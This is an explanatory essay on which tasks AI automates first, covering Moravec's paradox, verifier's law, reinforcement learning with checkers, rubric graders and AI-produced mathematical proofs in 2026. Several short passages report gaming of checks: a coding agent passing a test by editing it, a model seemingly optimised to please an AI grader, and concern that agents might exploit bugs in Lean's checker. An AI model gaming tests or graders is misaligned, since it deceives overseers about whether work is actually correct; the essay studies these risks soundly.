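In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He meant the popular version, which holds that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. He wrote that nobody has tested this claim. A test would rate a broad sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for machines, then plot one rating against the other. He argued that AI researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them, which are easy for one and hard for the other, and leave out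 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Every day, programmers solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines, without publishing anything about them. Tasks that are hard for both see so little progress that serious researchers mostly avoid them. If each of the four cells held 25 tasks, difficulty for people would be unrelated to difficulty for machines. But if you left out the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, the remaining 50 would show a perfect negative relationship.

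Where researchers have measured difficulty within one kind of task, the tasks that were harder for people also tended to be harder for AI models, contrary to the popular version of this view. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models, in five families that included mazes and sudoku. The average correlation between people and a model was between 0.59 and 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and −1 exact opposites. The correlations between models were no higher, at 0.60 to 0.72. Tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, two leading models of the time completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

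Some exceptions are the kind Moravec would expect. *CogToM* (2026) tested language models on understanding other minds. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. On the perception tasks, the experts always agreed, but the models' accuracy averaged below 30%.

Erdil can accept most of this, because he calls the correlation between human and machine difficulty weak and explicitly rejects the view that the two are unrelated. His argument needs only a difference between kinds of skill. One sudoku can be harder than another for everybody, while all sudokus are easier for machines than folding a shirt. Some of the missing tasks also matter less for automation than others. Hardly anyone earns a living by reading undeciphered scripts, so a machine's inability to read them protects few jobs. The easy tasks in the top left cell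 matter more. Judging brightness is an ancient skill that a trivial program can copy, so age and survival value don't make every part of seeing hard. So Narayanan's demand for a fair sample still applies, since Erdil too argues from selected examples.

Narayanan also objects that machines find reasoning easy only in closed domains, where the rules are complete. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks, but such programs broke down on real problems because they lacked common sense. Moravec acknowledged this in *The Universal Robot*, where he limited his claim to very narrow areas of rational thought and joked that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The dispute is about how far machine reasoning now extends beyond such areas. Narayanan thinks law and scientific research remain out of reach. The reason may have little to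 do with biology and may instead be that nobody can grade millions of legal arguments as quickly as a computer grades chess games.

He also suspects that abstract reasoning can't be learned without the older abilities beneath it. Zador assumed something similar in 2019, when he suggested that human intelligence might be a small step for machines once they had reached the level of a mouse. Language models are strong evidence against this. They learned to solve olympiad mathematics problems largely from text, without first learning to run, climb or find food. One can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, and that the models relied on what those people knew of the world. But developers can use that knowledge without first building a machine with a mouse's abilities.

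### Computer vision fell suddenly

Recognising objects is one of the oldest and most useful skills, and people once cited it as a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, machines improved sharply at it. The ideas behind the new programs mostly dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but the programs needed graphics chips, which researchers had only recently begun to use for AI. Narayanan warns that robotics could change as abruptly, and that relying on the paradox for job security is false comfort.

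Object recognition is the most damaging case for both the evolutionary account and Erdil's proxy. Nearly everyone can recognise a cat, while people differ hugely in their ability at the board game go, so machines should have mastered go first. They mastered it in 2016, some years after the jump in object recognition. Erdil's best defence is his other factor, data. The internet supplied huge numbers of photographs, and with enough examples a worse learning method can catch up with a better one. He can also say that labelling a photograph is only a small part of what animals use vision for. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because if an evolutionarily old task is automated early, good data can always be given as the reason.

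Physical Intelligence, the company behind the key-turning robot, gives evolution an even smaller role in explaining the paradox. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the paradox as a problem of sparse data. It says nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company fine-tuned a robot foundation model (a model pretrained on broad data and adapted to control robots) on household challenges, most of which needed less than nine hours of new data. The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a model without the robot pretraining never succeeded.

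That result supports the company's view that data can overcome the paradox, but it doesn't explain why robots need so much data. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who devised the challenges, told Scientific American that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. A person who can turn one sock inside out can do it with the next sock on the first try. Unlike data scarcity alone, the evolutionary account offers a reason for that difference.

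### An order without dates

The routine-work view groups novelists with plumbers because both do non-routine work, but the evolutionary account implies that novelists will be automated first. It also implies that folding towels, though simple and repetitive, will be automated late if the towels arrive in a heap. The account conflicts in places with the idea that machines first take over tasks whose results are easy to check. Anyone can see at a glance whether a key has turned, yet Erdil's reasoning puts such work late. He puts writing novels and setting corporate strategy fairly early, though nobody has a quick test for whether either is done well.

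*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies Erdil's theory to the whole American labour market. Three language models rated more than 19,000 tasks on four factors: how much people vary at the task, how much data exists, how much of the skill is tacit (hard to put into words), and how efficient the brain is at it. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. The scores correlate negatively with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The ratings don't test the theory, because the models applied definitions that Schaal had given them, and some of his examples came from software work. They do show that the theory's factors can conflict. Better-paid workers tend to rely more on tacit knowledge, which should protect senior managers, but the other factors tend to expose them.

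The evolutionary argument doesn't show when machines will master a skill, and Moravec based his dates on the price of computers instead. He estimated that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is some 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴. Extending the price trend, Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030 and machines to match people at even the hardest tasks to automate by about 2048. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement, and that a human-level system must first be trained, which takes data and far more computation than running it.

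The first stage of Moravec's earlier timetable did not happen on schedule. In 1991 he expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients.

Erdil's dates don't come from evolution either. He told Barnett that a system that could do any remote job was perhaps 30 years away, down from the 40 he had given in late 2023, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He had also thought that gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad might take about twice as long as it did. To get a date from the evolutionary account, he would need to know how much better the brain's methods for movement are than a robot's and how quickly developers can close the gap or make up for it with data, and he can't work out either from a skill's history.

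Holson's forecast shows that expected dates can change a lot while the expected order of tasks stays the same. When he published his challenges in September 2025, he expected the hardest to take a year or more and thought home robots were at least 15 years away. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, and he cut his estimate for home robots to at least six years.

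## The view that tasks with cheap checks go first

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. In the routine-work view, the order of automation depends instead on the rules a worker can state, and in the evolutionary view it depends on the history of the skill.

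Checking a task can take far less work than doing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. People can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and with a thorough set of test cases, people can see whether a program works without reading it line by line.

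### Wei's five conditions

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to four tasks.

| Condition | Sudoku | Coding task with tests | Legal brief | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since lawyers disagree about strategy | Mostly, once people choose a measure of health |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Usually | No, it takes hours to read and months to get a ruling | No, it takes years |
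| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many lawyers | Only with many volunteers |
| Low-noise: the verdict tracks real quality | Yes | Depends on the tests | No, a weak brief can win a strong case | Poorly, since people cheat on diets |
| Graded: solutions can be ranked | Barely | Yes, by tests passed or by speed | Roughly | Yes, for example by blood pressure |

In Wei's diet example, proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether this improves a population's health takes years. The problem is mainly the delay, since people agree fairly well on what health is. The brief does poorly on nearly every row. Wei considers graded scores the easiest condition to do without, because developers can average pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a finer score.

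Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. His sample therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't tell from it whether AI learns them more slowly. Narayanan criticized Moravec's paradox on similar grounds. The better argument for Wei's rule comes from how training works.

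### Why a model learns nothing from uniform failure

In a common form of reinforcement learning, which *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes, the model makes a group of G attempts at one problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training program then computes how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

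Here r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In its simplest form, the update to the model's adjustable numbers θ is

θ ← θ + α · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)

where π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model produces attempt yᵢ, ∇log π(yᵢ) is the change in θ that would raise this probability fastest, and α is a small step size.

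Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an A of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The update makes the successful attempt considerably more likely and the failures slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and θ does not change.

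*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that chance is 99% when p is one half, about 8% when p is 1%, and about eight in a million when p is one in a million.

A perfect checker can therefore be useless for finding the answer. A login page instantly and correctly rejects wrong guesses at a random twenty-character password, but it doesn't show how close a guess was. Wei excludes such cases by limiting his rule to solvable tasks. That makes the rule hard to refute, because whenever AI fails at an easily checked task, someone can say the task wasn't solvable.

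Developers try to get around the problem by giving partial credit. *RLVP* (2026) describes four attempts to fix a bug, all of which fail a hidden test. The developers add points for running tests or making measurable progress and subtract points for destructive commands. The attempts then have different scores, so the model can learn from them. Methods that credit individual steps don't always help. Two of them judge a step by trying to finish the task from there, and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that this only works if some of those tries succeed. The first successes often come from pretraining, since a model trained on many programs will sometimes write a correct one.

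The checker only has to be available during training. *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of competition mathematics, where no program can mark a final answer without the answer key. Developers train a model on old problems that have keys, hoping it will also solve new ones that don't. Someone who later asks the model a new question may have no easy way to check the reply.

### The arithmetic of guessing and checking

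A checker can also help without any training, if a program generates answers until one passes. Suppose the checker is perfect and each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others. The program then has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding a right answer within 500 attempts.

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones. Of 500 attempts, about 5 are right, and the checker accepts those along with about 10 of the 495 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise that share, because right and wrong acceptances grow in proportion. In general, if a share p of attempts are right and the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is p / (p + (1 − p)f).

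| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 0.01% of wrong ones | The same, if it passes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 1% | 99% | 34% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.5% |

Harder problems need better checkers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models of varying strength write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then tested the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

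When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm done by bad programs that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten. In the example above, where a third of accepted answers are right, suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c. An accepted answer is then worth 1/3 − 2c/3 on average, so the search does more harm than good if c exceeds one half.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that tests are imperfect checkers because they examine only what a program does on chosen inputs. A proof assistant, by contrast, checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic and rejects any invalid proof, so adding computing power keeps producing more correct results.

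### Three kinds of task that fell early

Machines have quickly become better at answering well-defined questions, as scores on Humanity's Last Exam show. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes the exam as 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects, each with an unambiguous answer that a program can mark. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), reported a best score of 8%. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

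More of the remaining errors are on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% overall. It scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. One possible reason is that practice on other questions can improve how a model reasons but can't supply an obscure fact.

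Models still make mistakes on easy questions with equally clear answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. Moravec's account of old skills explains that pattern, but the ease of checking answers doesn't.

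In bounded optimisation, the known score serves as the check. Silver and colleagues (2017) gave the program AlphaGo Zero only the rules of go in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and training reinforced whatever led to wins. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

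AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies a similar idea to algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, the user's evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A program can quickly check that the inner hexagons don't overlap and measure the outer one, so the problem meets all five of Wei's conditions.

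*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's researchers have also used AlphaEvolve for data centre scheduling and circuit design. The method doesn't depend on Google's software, since an open-source system called *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But someone has to write the evaluator, and the experts who used AlphaEvolve in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

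Symbolic manipulation has the best checkers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians already had a proof, and the model rewrote it so that a computer could check every step. Finding new proofs also takes ideas, which raises the separate question of abstract thinking. A proof assistant can also replace the answer key in training. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the most common answer among a model's repeated attempts earns a reward only if a formal proof confirms it. The proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question, so a person may still have to.

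### Where the rule runs into trouble

An imperfect checker does more damage in training than in a search. If 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and 2% of the wrong ones, about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Training then reinforces whatever got them past the checker. For example, a coding agent can pass a test by changing it, so *RLVP* penalizes editing test files.

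Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

A model can also score well on tests that leave out much of what an employer cares about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Artificial Analysis measured its score at 42% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as grading, so the gap can't be attributed to grading alone.

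Delays in getting results are harder to eliminate. If a business strategy takes five years to show results, a developer who waits for them before each round of training gets two rounds in a decade. Testing a thousand strategies at once gives more data per round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. The problem is milder in robotics. A camera can show immediately whether a key has turned, but each attempt still occupies a robot.

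Translation is a harder case for Wei's rule. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists it among tasks that take nearly as much work to check as to do, because a careful checker has to translate the passage again. Yet language models learned to translate well largely from pretraining. Wei could reply that pretraining has an easy check, which is to compare the model's prediction with the next word in the text. But that check measures how closely the model's output resembles what people wrote, and it exists for anything people have written down in quantity. If it counts, the rule no longer distinguishes writing poems from solving equations.

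A narrower version of the rule survives this objection. Examples can bring a model to roughly the level of the people who produced them, and checks that take little time or money let it go further. Machines should then surpass the best people first on tasks with such checks, but they can reach ordinary competence early in any field with enough examples. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Claude Fable 5.2 made large gains over Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks, but Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two where a judge evaluates a finished piece of work. Skills can also spread beyond the tasks in training. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it never explicitly trained on.

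### Rubrics and model graders

Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to work that has no exact check. One method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model mark which ones an answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has a weight, and an exact check is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

A rubric for a legal brief might give 5 points for citing the controlling cases, 5 for stating the facts correctly, 3 for answering the opponent's best argument and 1 for keeping to the page limit. A brief that ignores the opponent's argument but does everything else would get 11 of 14 points, or 79%. Partial scores can also distinguish between attempts when all of them fall short.

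Rubrics can improve training even where exact checks exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that experts have written rubrics to evaluate research replication and high-stakes professional reasoning.

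A rubric helps most when it breaks a vague judgement into questions that are easier to answer. If the task is to grade a legal brief, a model with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, but the rubric makes it little easier to tell whether an argument would persuade a judge. Training may then improve the citations without making the brief more persuasive, or make it persuasive only to the model that grades it.

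A second model used as a grader may also make the same mistakes as the first. In the search where each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and the checker passes 2% of wrong answers, 34% of accepted answers are right. Adding a second checker that also passes 2% raises that share to 96% if its errors are independent of the first one's, because only 0.04% of wrong answers get past both. If both checkers miss exactly the same errors, the share stays at 34%. Models that learned from similar data probably fall somewhere in between, and a developer can't find out where without some independent way of checking.

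### When checking becomes the constraint

So far the checker has mattered mainly for what developers can train a model to do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens when firms use the model, and argue that checking its output will become the main limit on its economic value. In their model, a task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power grows, and a separate cost to check:

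cost to check = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The delay t ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee a bad outcome. A firm can afford to check a task if the cost is below its budget B, that is, if t is less than B × S / w.

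| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: firms use machines and check the results | Runaway risk zone: firms are tempted to use machines without checking |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can judge | Pure tacit zone: people do work that is hard to judge |

Catalini and colleagues expect computing power to move tasks from the bottom row to the top, while the right-hand column may grow because checkers become scarce. People build up experience by doing the kind of work that machines take over. In the simplified model, experience settles at the total time people spend on such work and on simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If machines take over half of the work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves, and so does the longest delay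 that firms can tolerate. They call this the missing junior loop. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray cites a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI as an early sign of it.

The model fits the first years of adoption. Chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first, and a user can judge each of them in seconds. The model's prediction of a growing bottleneck depends on people continuing to do the checking. Proof assistants and test suites already do some of it with computing power alone, and better monitoring can show sooner whether work has succeeded, as the paper acknowledges. The paper is more pessimistic about using AI to check AI, because it assumes that the checker will share the blind spots of the system it checks.

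Machines may also replace people in tasks where checking the work is expensive. The paper predicts that firms will often skip the check, since they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk. Which tasks firms automate therefore depends partly on who pays for mistakes. In radiology, for example, malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, which gives hospitals a reason to keep paying for the review.

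## Does abstract thinking hold out? Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

The three accounts disagree most openly about abstract thinking. Frey and Osborne's classifier gave mathematicians a 4.7% chance of automation. Erdil expected the abstract parts of mathematics to fall early because humans developed the skill so recently, and Wei's rule implies that machines will master any part of mathematics that someone can check. During 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including the most famous one. Researchers still dispute whether they did so by thinking abstractly.

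### Why people expected it to resist

The AI researcher François Chollet gave one reason for doubt in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which distinguished skill at a task from the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Developers can produce skill at almost any single task with enough examples or built-in knowledge, so a high score at go shows little about how a program would handle an unfamiliar game. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to gain skill at unfamiliar tasks. If one program learns a new card game in ten hands and another takes ten million to play equally well, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games, so it does poorly by this standard.

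The history of mathematics gave another reason to expect that it would be hard to automate. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s using modular forms, whose theory mathematicians developed long after Fermat's death. A go program chooses among at most 361 points on a board, whereas a mathematician may need a definition that nobody has written down yet, and it is hard to see how a program could find one by searching through known moves.

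### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI, around his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little. When Chollet and colleagues introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%.

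ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, also removes the instructions. The solver enters a small turn-based game without being told what its actions do or how to win. It has to infer the rules by trying actions, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the solver uses compared with people, so trying everything scores poorly. At launch, people could solve all the games, and the leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz's reviews of the two newest models, already cited, give the scores for November 2026.

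| Test | Earlier best models | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | No score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Changing the setup raises the same model's score by 30 points, which suggests the test measures more than abstraction. OpenAI had found the same with an older model, GPT-5.6, whose score rose when the setup kept its reasoning from turn to turn and condensed the record of a long game. A model that loses this information has to work out the rules again, which is mostly a failure of memory.

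These scores show that language models can handle an unfamiliar game. They count the actions a model takes in the game but not its earlier training, so they don't measure efficiency in Chollet's full sense. Developers had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar games. People also bring years of experience to the test, and nobody has a good way to compare that with a training run.

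### From ten problems to four thousand

Early in 2026, grading proofs was one of the main difficulties with research mathematics. Experts had set ten problems for a challenge called First Proof, and a couple had been open for years before the experts solved them. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and cautioned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

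By August, OpenAI had a cheaper way to grade its model's proofs, which was to translate them into Lean, a proof assistant that checks them by computer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. Finding all the solutions took about $2,000 of computation. People then used the model to write up the arguments, and afterwards the model translated each one into Lean.

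On 6 October, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, one for each problem. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The table combines these totals with percentages from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

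| Outcome | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | About 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | About 37 | 0.9% |
| No published result | About 3,630 | 90.7% |

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. They consider at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for research at this level.

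On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Nobody had previously proved that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The more the proof relies on ideas from that work, the less it shows about a machine's ability to form its own.

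### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, so primes get rarer as numbers grow. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the rest. The count of primes up to n would then differ from its expected value by about √n. According to the hypothesis, the real count differs by no more than that, apart from a logarithmic factor. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and if the hypothesis is true, that count differs from its expected value by at most roughly 10¹².

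In its usual form, the hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove this and failed, but Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, with the help of decades of human research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By October AI had proved that no nontrivial zero lies more than 3/8 from the line, which cuts the error in the example to roughly 10²¹. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had made with Claude.

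Much of the groundwork was old. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which objects resembling polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a polynomial that vanishes several times at every point being counted. This limits the number of points. For example, a polynomial of degree 12 can vanish three times at no more than four points. But the method relies on derivatives, and whole numbers can't be differentiated.

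*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had noticed two different ideas in a simplified problem and wanted to combine them, so he steered Claude to a setting where whole numbers might behave in the same way. Together they arrived at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates a repetition of the vanishing. Claude proposed that a sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments. His timeline starts with a result on Stepanov determinants that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so some of the groundwork seems to have come from a rival company's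 system.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that number a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages.

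It took volunteers about a day to check the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct. They checked four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts have vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
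3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Breitner had just written one of them, and he explains why in *Riemann con leche* (2026). During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's own checker, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

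Lean checks only the formal proof, so an accompanying written proof may differ from it. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Riemann proof has no written argument to compare with the Lean version.

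### Search or concepts?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, thinks these results are weak evidence about abstract thinking in general. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and that it depended on Lean and a two-million-line library that people had built over years. Business and biology have nothing like either. He had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof, and he likens the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he describes as brute force that generalised to little else.

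Human guidance can't explain the October results if most of them came from one prompt. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus wrote that the results might be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean where answers are verifiable, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. His complaint about disclosure has some support, since Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

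Brute force is an unlikely explanation, however, because the results took too little computing. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If one serious attempt at a proof takes 20,000 tokens, the top of that range allows a thousand attempts, whereas Deep Blue examined some 200 million chess positions a second. Even a perfect checker can find a correct proof only if the model has produced one, so on the problems it solved, the model must have had something like a one-in-a-thousand chance or better per attempt. Blindly recombining known steps would succeed far less often on a problem that had defeated specialists.

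According to OpenAI, the model formalised its arguments for the ten August problems in Lean only after it had found them and people had written them up. Lean may well have helped in training, where proof checkers let a model learn from its successes. Searching for counterexamples is the part of mathematics that looks most like brute force, since one case can refute a general claim, but only 21% of the October results are counterexamples.

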